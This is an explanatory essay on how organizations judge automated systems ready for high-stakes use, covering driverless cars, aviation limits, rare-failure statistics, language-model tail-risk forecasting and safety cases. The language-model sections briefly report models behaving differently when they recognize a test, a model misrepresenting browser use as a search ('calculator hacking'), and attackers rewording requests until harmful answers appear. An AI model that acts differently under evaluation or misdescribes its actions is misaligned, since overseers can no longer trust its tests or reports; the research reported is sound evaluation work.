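# How organizations decide that an automated system is ready for high-stakes use

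## What does it mean for an automated system to be ready?

A readiness decision determines whether an organization may use a particular version of an automated system for a particular purpose under stated conditions. The system might be a flight computer, a missile's targeting software, a program that reads X-rays or a general-purpose AI model. In every case, the organization must decide before the best evidence exists, because nobody knows how often a system harms people in ordinary use until people are using it. Someone must judge from tests and analysis whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and take responsibility for that judgment.

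### The parts of the decision

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has to decide whether new driving software is ready before putting it on its fleet. A new release might, for example, be able to drive in denser fog than the old one could. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company reviews such releases.

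Waymo's reviewers approve one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform, for one service such as ride-hailing, rather than the company's technology in general. They also specify the weather, the cities and the size of the deployment. These places, uses and circumstances are the system's operating conditions, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain". If the reviewers trust a release but doubt its performance in fog, they can approve it and exclude fog from its operating conditions.

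The acceptance criteria come next. These are conditions, set before the evaluation, that the system or its development process must meet. Waymo has twelve, and it sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle begins. Setting targets first matters because a team that chooses the pass mark after seeing the score can always choose one that the system meets.

The evidence for the release comes from simulation, closed courses, public roads, and the records of earlier releases where they are still relevant. If an earlier release never drove in dense fog, its record provides little evidence of how the new release will perform in those conditions.

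A named person or body then signs off, which means formally approving the use and accepting the remaining risk. At Waymo, a Safety Board does this on the recommendation of a committee of senior leaders.

The last part is change control, the rule for which later changes need a new approval. Without such a rule, an approval gradually comes to cover a system that nobody evaluated. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists three triggers for a new review: software updates that affect safety, expansion into new areas, and a new vehicle platform. Somebody still has to decide which software updates affect safety. California also checks some changes. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo attached a map of the operating conditions that the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved on November 21, 2025, and noted the department's approval of a new vehicle platform.

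### Hazard, risk and residual risk

These reviews use terms that predate driverless cars. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely somebody is to slip and how badly the fall would hurt them.

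The ISO/IEC guide breaks probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the fog example, the risk to pedestrians depends on how often the car meets them in fog, how often it fails to detect one, whether either party can still get out of the way, and how fast the car is going. Engineers can work on any of these, and the people who sign can also change the risk because they control exposure. If a release would cause one serious crash per ten million miles (an invented figure), the same software would cause an expected 0.1 crashes under a limit of one million miles and five under a limit of fifty million.

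Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the planned safeguards are in place. The amount depends on whose safeguards are counted. The entry *residual risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an international technical dictionary, separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user's. For example, a weapon that is hazardous when it leaves the factory may be acceptable with a trained crew and a fenced range. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system still carries some risk. Their guide advises against using the word "safe" where readers might take it as a guarantee.

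The estimate depends on verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its use requires. A car can pass verification by stopping for every pedestrian its specification describes, yet still hit a person pushing a bicycle across a highway if the specification omits that case. Favarò and colleagues therefore treat missing requirements as a source of risk separate from malfunctions.

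### How safe is safe enough?

In civil aviation, readiness is defined partly by numerical limits on the probability of failure. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, sets lower limits for failures with more severe effects.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
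| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last row gives the number for what the FAA calls "extremely improbable", meaning a failure that nobody expects in the whole life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a given catastrophic failure has about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet. The target applies separately to each of the many possible catastrophic failures on an aircraft.

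The FAA treats a calculation that meets the target as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough, because the result depends on uncertain data and assumptions. Designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and they must assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely they seem. For mistakes in requirements or code, as opposed to parts that break, the FAA relies heavily on control of the development process.

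A second standard compares the system with whatever does the job now. Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), calls for principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The government was still consulting on the draft in June 2026. Many medical devices reach the US market through a similar comparison, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such a standard is easy to explain, but it accepts any faults in whatever it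 uses for comparison.

British workplace law instead requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, an employer has to adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not. In most workplaces, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with recognized good practice. If a new technology has no recognized good practice, the employer has to argue from first principles, and HSE admits that there is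 no simple formula for doing this.

The car industry's usual standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo applies it by comparing a release with its twelve sets of targets and then judging the results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine all of such a system's risks into one figure. Their paper does not give the targets. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found the same idea in the United Nations and European Union rules for automated driving, with human driving performance as the baseline, so the standards overlap in practice. The EU rule ties its criteria to the system's operating conditions, but the UN rule does not. Without that link, a comparison with human drivers means little, because it doesn't specify the roads or the weather.

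The same car can meet one of these standards and fail another. A car that crashes less often than a careful human would meet the British standard for safe driving, but it could fail ALARP if a cheap extra sensor would prevent half the remaining crashes. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several driverless-vehicle companies, found no generally effective method for setting acceptance criteria. One participant said that the acceptable level of overall safety may be a matter of ethical, legal and organizational judgment. More testing will not supply that judgment, and ISO/IEC likewise define tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society".

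### Technology readiness levels

The best-known scale with "readiness" in its name measures something else. NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s, and the Pentagon endorsed them in 2001, after congressional auditors had linked immature technology to late and over-budget weapons. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) describes nine levels, which in simplified form are these:

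| Level | What the developers have shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles |
| 2 | A possible application, still speculative |
| 3 | Laboratory proof of the critical function |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components working in a simulation of the important and stressful conditions of use |
| 6 | A prototype working in such conditions |
| 7 | A prototype working in the real operational environment |
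| 8 | The finished system passing its tests under expected conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeding in actual missions |

Assessors assign a level to each critical technology in a program, such as a new engine or guidance system, rather than to the program as a whole. Managers use the levels to help decide whether a technology is mature enough to build into a larger system. A major US weapons program cannot enter full development until an official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a "relevant environment", the phrase used to define levels 5 and 6. Under the guidebook, a technology should reach level 7 by the later decision to start production.

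A high level is evidence about performance. For the middle and upper levels, the guidebook calls for evidence across the full range of intended uses, and a few demonstrations in favorable conditions are not enough. But every level concerns whether the technology performs its function. Level 9 requires success in real missions and sets no limit on how often the system may injure someone. The guidebook also states that the levels do not measure whether a design is valid. A sensor that has worked for years on dry desert roads could deserve a 9, but a company that moved it to a foggy coastal city would still need to make a new readiness decision.

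The scale also barely covers the people who work with the machine. In August 2025 the Department of Defense adopted a separate set of human readiness levels. It acknowledged in its announcement, *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), that it had never had a comparable measure for people.

### Who approves, and what they stand to gain

The most familiar arrangement is for a regulator to approve the system before use. Britain's act requires the Secretary of State to decide whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally before authorizing it. A regulator can also delegate some of the work, as the FAA does when it allows some aircraft manufacturers to appoint their own employees to check designs and make findings on its behalf. The FAA keeps the legal authority.

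Under self-certification, a company declares that its own product meets the required standards, and no official approves it in advance. American carmakers do this for federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Waymo's internal review resembles self-certification, but in California the company also needs the state's permission, so one deployment can go through two kinds of approval.

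In the fourth arrangement, the user, meaning the organization that will operate the system, decides whether to accept the risk. The US military does this for its own equipment. A briefing for the National Defense Industrial Association, NDIA (2014), quotes a Pentagon instruction under which a program manager may accept low and medium risks, a more senior program executive must accept serious ones, and the top acquisition official of the service must accept high ones. A representative of the users must formally concur on serious and high risks. According to another NDIA briefing, an acceptance holds only for a given configuration and environment. Under the military standard reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*, the responsible official must accept a risk again if experience in the field shows that it is greater than people thought. User acceptance makes most sense where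 the people at risk have a voice in the decision, unlike pedestrians when a taxi company decides.

The choice among these arrangements matters more because the evidence usually doesn't settle whether a system is ready. Somebody has to decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a cost is grossly disproportionate, or an update is important enough for a new review, and a reasonable person could often decide either way. An approver who gains from release can favor approval in every close case without falsifying any tests. A company that holds back a good product bears most of the loss itself, in revenue and perhaps in market position, but when it releases a bad one, strangers bear part of the loss. Outside approvers have interests too. A ministry may want a domestic industry to succeed, and a military service may badly want the weapon it is reviewing.

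Organizations therefore try to limit how much the people who judge a system ready stand to gain from approving it. The Pentagon's ladder takes decisions about the worst risks away from the manager whose schedule depends on accepting them. At Waymo, people who neither developed nor applied the evaluation methods write the argument that those methods are sound, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. All of these people work for Waymo, as do the members of the board that signs off. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has been enough to block an entire deployment, which suggests that the process can stop a release. They do not say which deployment was blocked or what the delay cost the company.

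## How much testing does it take to show that a rare failure is rare?

Suppose a system passes a thousand tests without a failure. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 2,000, because a system with that rate would pass all thousand tests about 61% of the time. A clean record therefore only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and the people who approve the system need to know what that limit is.

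### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

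p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower. Showing that a failure happens less than once in N trials takes about 3N clean trials for 95% confidence and 4.6N for 99%. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 4.7 in 1,000, and the tester would need nearly 60% more trials, all of them clean, to bring it back to 3 in 1,000.

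### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

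Even this is optimistic. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths in 275 million miles, and would get through them without one only 5% of the time. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, and it usually has to show an improvement as well. Kalra and Paddock's figures for such tests are much larger:

| What the company wants to show about deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
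| The rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 5% lower | 215 billion |

The mileages in the last two rows give the company an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With 5 billion miles, its chance of detecting the 20% improvement would be only 50%. The required mileage grows so quickly as the improvement gets smaller because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. An improvement half as large takes roughly four times as much driving. The human death rate also changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), so a company that drove for decades would end up comparing its cars with drivers of the past.

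In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) called the resulting timescales silly and asked why anyone would assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already put its system into use, so the fleet can supply evidence only for later decisions.

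### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion flight hours, is far too low to verify by testing. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software. They found that reliability growth models, which project a future failure rate from the trend as testers find and fix faults, would also require far too much testing.

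Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two teams separately write programs for the same job, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But both teams can mishandle the same difficult input, and it would again take billions of hours of testing to show that this almost never happens.

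Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using a Bayesian approach, which starts with the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence and then updates them. Engineers might be 90% sure that a flight computer fails once in a billion hours, but see a 10% chance that a hidden design fault makes it fail once in 100,000. They then run it for 5,000 hours without a failure. A computer with the fault would survive that long about 95% of the time, so the probability they assign to the fault should fall only from 10% to 9.6%. Getting it down to 1% would take about 240,000 failure-free hours. In a message that Derek Jones quotes, Strigini recalls that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had. He and Littlewood also thought the other evidence was too weak to justify that confidence.

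Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the operating record is the only evidence and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strigini, who sets out both assumptions in the same message, accepts that the second is normally false. He still considers the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under these ideal conditions is certainly too strong for real ones.

Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later dropped the first assumption, because developers take precautions that give some grounds for confidence in a driverless car before it drives a mile. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a limited prior confidence, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the human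 rate, where a car that is deadlier than a human driver is hardest to detect. About 76 million miles without a death would then justify 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than a human driver, compared with 275 million under the classical calculation. If the assessor begins only 50% sure, the requirement rises to about 300 million miles. The mileage needed therefore depends heavily on the strength of the earlier evidence, and someone has to defend the starting figure.

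### When the test does not match the use

For a chatbot, each test prompt can count as a trial. If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could produce up to 30,000 harmful answers daily and still be consistent with the test. Lowering the bound to one harmful answer a day would take 300 million test prompts with no harmful answers. These figures assume the grader never misses a harmful answer. If it misses half of them, the bound of 30,000 a day doubles to 60,000.

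The prompts must also be independent. If a developer produces 10,000 prompts by varying 100 templates, and the model responds the same way to every variant of a template, the test effectively contains about 100 trials and the bound is 3%. And the prompts must be a fair sample of what users will type, which is hardest to arrange when some users are trying to make the model fail. An attacker can rephrase a request until something works, then publish the wording so that thousands of people can use it.

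Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the system. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million attempts. For a rewording that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. Repeating the same request can also produce harmful answers that a single attempt misses. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when each was sampled 10,000 times.

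The rule also applies only if the system stays the same throughout. When a car's software is updated, the count of miles without a failure strictly starts again at zero, even if the new version is safer, unless someone can argue that the old miles are still relevant. A chatbot's conditions of use can change even when the model doesn't, because developers can change the instructions that accompany every conversation and users bring new tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to instructions may explain some of the variation. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently in it than they do in use.

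### Ways round the limit

Since nobody can run three billion hours of tests, organizations combine testing with other grounds for confidence. One is a standard for the development process, with rules for how engineers write requirements, review code and check each requirement. Relying on such a standard assumes that careful work leaves few dangerous faults. That is plausible, but nobody knows how to convert care into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

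Simulation lets a company test a car over far more miles than it could drive on real roads, and concentrate those miles on difficult situations. The simulated miles count as evidence only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes real failures. If its designers left out the spray from a truck's tires, the company can't learn how the car drives through spray, even from a billion simulated miles. The company also has to know how common each situation is on real roads before it can estimate a failure rate from simulated failures.

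Near-misses and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that automated cars match human drivers on injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for crashes. Using minor events as a proxy for deaths assumes that the ratio between the two stays roughly the same. Human drivers had about 174 reported crashes per death, but a computer may fail differently. A car that almost never has a minor crash could still, very occasionally, fail to detect a stopped truck at highway speed. An early outside comparison, made after Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, suggested that they might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers, but there were too few miles to draw conclusions about injuries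 or deaths.

An organization can also accept the uncertainty and limit exposure. If the chatbot that passed 10,000 test prompts is first released to users who hold 10,000 conversations a day, the same bound allows about three harmful answers a day instead of 30,000. In a staged rollout, the organization starts with a small group like this and expands the release after each period in which results confirm its predictions. This approach assumes that the early users resemble the later ones and that the organization can survive the failures it finds. It is less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic, because limiting exposure reduces the likelihood of that failure but not its severity.

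Monitoring after release supplies the evidence that was missing beforehand, if someone notices the failures and can correct the system before they do too much damage. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations that officials revise as results come in. The public still bears some of the risk while the evidence accumulates.

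### Forecasting the rare failures of language models

A researcher can give a language model the same prompt thousands of times, or calculate the probability that it will produce a particular sentence. This can show that a prompt that passes an ordinary test has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Several recent methods use these probabilities.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, measured this probability for each prompt in a test set and looked at the highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that −log(−log Q(n)) should rise roughly in a straight line with log n. The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

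In their main test, the researchers used prompts seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Such a forecast could warn a developer of a danger the test set had missed, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. The researchers checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, while a popular service may need forecasts for a much larger multiple.

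Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 0.00002, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights estimates the original model's failure rate. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm, and each estimate applies to only one prompt.

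Rarer failures are even harder to measure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for proof of safety. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate when they weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, but the method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety reviewer might.

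In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could produce realistic examples of a rare behavior with little computation, which would help researchers study the behavior and estimate its frequency. They first collected a billion responses from one small model to have a correct answer to compare against. No method met both goals. Writing special instructions for the model took little computation but gave unrepresentative examples, and the methods that came closest to the correct answer still had to sample the model many times to find examples to learn from. The behaviors were simple ones, such as profanity, that a program could detect in short answers, so the methods are unlikely to do better on harder cases.

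Williams and colleagues estimated the frequency of misbehavior in ordinary use more directly. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had a new model write a replacement, and counted the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, they recorded their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real results. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially.

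The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service. Simulated driving has the same weakness, although here the developers could measure the error after release.

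Sample size also limits how rare a failure testing can detect. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real replies after release for new kinds of misaligned behavior and found none. If the check never missed a case, the rule of three would put the upper bound on one behavior's frequency at about 0.0004%. They claimed a looser bound of 0.003%, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behavior only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. OpenAI expects the simulation to measure frequencies no lower than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a behavior at that frequency would occur 500 times daily. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so OpenAI still uses adversarial testing, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model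 fail. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but they don't measure how often it will happen in ordinary use.

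## What does a safety case add to test results?

A chatbot may refuse 10,000 harmful requests in a row, but someone still has to explain why that result and all the others justify putting it into use. A safety case is a written argument that does this. Most engineers use the definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which calls for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

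*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into a claim, the evidence, and the argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Most safety standards specify only the evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but doesn't explicitly state the reasons for them. The committee that wrote it presumably had reasons, but a developer who wants to use a different method has to show that it is just as good without knowing what they were.

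### Building the argument

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The safety case first has to define the terms in that claim. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The case then makes a subclaim for each of the three entries in the hazard log, a list of the ways the pump could harm someone. Hawkins doesn't provide arguments or evidence for these subclaims, so those in this table are hypothetical.

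| Subclaim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of dangerously low blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable | A separate cutoff stops an overdose even if the main software fails | Tests of the cutoff with deliberate software faults |
| The risk of dangerously high blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable | An alarm sounds early enough for the patient to inject insulin by hand | Tests with blocked tubes |
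| The risk of infection is as low as reasonably practicable | Every part that touches the patient is sterile and disposable | Sterilization records |

The safety case adds the reasoning in the middle column. Tests of the cutoff are good evidence about overdoses only if the cutoff works independently of the main software, and writing that reasoning down lets a reviewer check it.

Suppose somebody points out that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions to their materials. This is a defeater, a reason to doubt some part of the argument. None of the evidence in the table is about allergic reactions. Even if the pump passed every dosing test, the top claim would still lack support, because the hazard log was incomplete. In Hawkins's example, the developers add allergic reactions to the log and write a fourth subclaim, which then needs its own evidence.

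By leaving out allergic reactions, the case implies that they aren't a danger, and the allergy reports are evidence that they are. Other defeaters undermine the evidence's support for the claim without showing that the claim is false. If the factory has changed the pump since the engineers wrote the design document, the pump may still be safe, but the case describes a different pump. Hawkins's developers respond by arguing that their process keeps the document accurate. To address the worry that patients might modify the pump, they cite tests showing that it is tamper-proof. Patients may also ignore the user's guide, and the answer to that depends on training records and audits that won't exist until people are using the pump. At the time of approval, the organization can only promise to provide this evidence, so someone has to check later that it did.

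Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram, using a system such as Goal Structuring Notation. Before such notations were common, reviewers of long prose cases often had to piece the argument together themselves. Even with a clear diagram, reviewers have to decide whether to accept the case. Its arguments make a conclusion more likely without proving it, and Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is.

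### Piper Alpha and the duty to argue

Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and a 1965 law required them. Early safety cases were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s, Britain considered adopting an American reactor whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. Engineers had no good way to cover computers in a narrative, so they began adding an explicit argument that connected the evidence to the safety goals.

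The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after a much larger disaster. On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary summarized its findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the government had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. But the inspection system put too little emphasis on checking how Occidental managed safety, and the company's senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well.

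Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case covering safety management, control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for workers, and evacuation. A new platform could not start operating until the regulator had accepted its case. Most rules would set goals instead of prescribing equipment, though Cullen expected some detailed rules to remain. The government accepted the recommendations, and the new regulations took effect on May 31, 1993, according to HSE.

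Barrell (1992), head of HSE's new offshore division, explained the change from the regulator's side in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The operator of an onshore chemical plant only had to give the authorities certain information, whereas an offshore operator bore the burden of proving that its arrangements were adequate. Even a company that had installed every item on an official list would have to show that the people on its particular platform could survive a fire and get off. Kelly (2003) describes a similar shift across Europe, from compliance with safety codes toward arguments by developers and operators that their own systems are acceptably safe.

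### UL 4600

Driverless vehicles are too new for any regulator to write a complete list of safe designs, and developers such as Waymo build safety cases for their cars. The American standard UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that the standard also covers driverless trucks. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard's approach as claim-based. The developer chooses the argument, but the argument must address topics that the standard prescribes, such as the reliability of the vehicle's hardware and software for machine learning and for sensing its surroundings.

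The standard also lists prompts for developers to consider under each topic. Its scope clause, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes these lists as incomplete and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A company could therefore respond to every prompt and still have a bad safety case.

The checks on the argument are mostly internal. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts within the development team assess the technical substance, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that this assessor may be an employee of the same company. The company doesn't have to publish the case, and the assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the contents of the case. If a vehicle conforms to UL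 4600, outsiders can infer that someone checked the paperwork carefully, but they can't judge the argument itself.

### Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up its safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The government commissioned a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

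The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case was supposed to find dangers that this record had not yet revealed, but people who believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look for them.

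Haddon-Cave also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss. His review is therefore strong evidence that an organization can pay for a safety case and get no protection from it, but weaker evidence against the method itself.

### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, thinks the problem is more general. She criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarized her criticisms in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main objection is that people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't, and that the reviewers who read their argument are prone to the same confirmation bias. In a later post, she argued that a company following a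 required process avoids this bias because it can't choose what to tell the regulator.

The required process could still have gaps because, as Rushby points out, such rules are based on experience with earlier systems. Aviation's software rules have an excellent record, but that record becomes less relevant as aircraft systems change. Leveson's alternative is therefore most convincing for a new system that closely resembles old ones.

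Her practical objections are harder to answer. A regulator needs enough experts who can evaluate any argument a company might invent. By her count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She also reported that some American companies favored safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedural rules.

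Leveson also complained that supporters had produced little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees that there are few rigorous studies, and adds that it is hard to prove a safety case prevented a disaster. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore system while working for HSE. He argues that Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod and gave no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases.

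According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the reform. But the government was also building a new regulator, whose budget Barrell expected to rise from £13 million to £35 million in four years, so safety cases may explain only part of the decline. A 2003 review for HSE found good support for the view that safety cases improved the way companies identified hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one. This benefit is plausible, but the review covered perceived benefits and did not measure how many accidents safety cases prevented.

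### Arguing against approval

Supporters of safety cases largely accept the point about bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible criticism that deserves consideration. Wilkinson's answer is a strong regulator that challenges every case. Independent reviewers are not enough by themselves, since the Nimrod team had an independent adviser.

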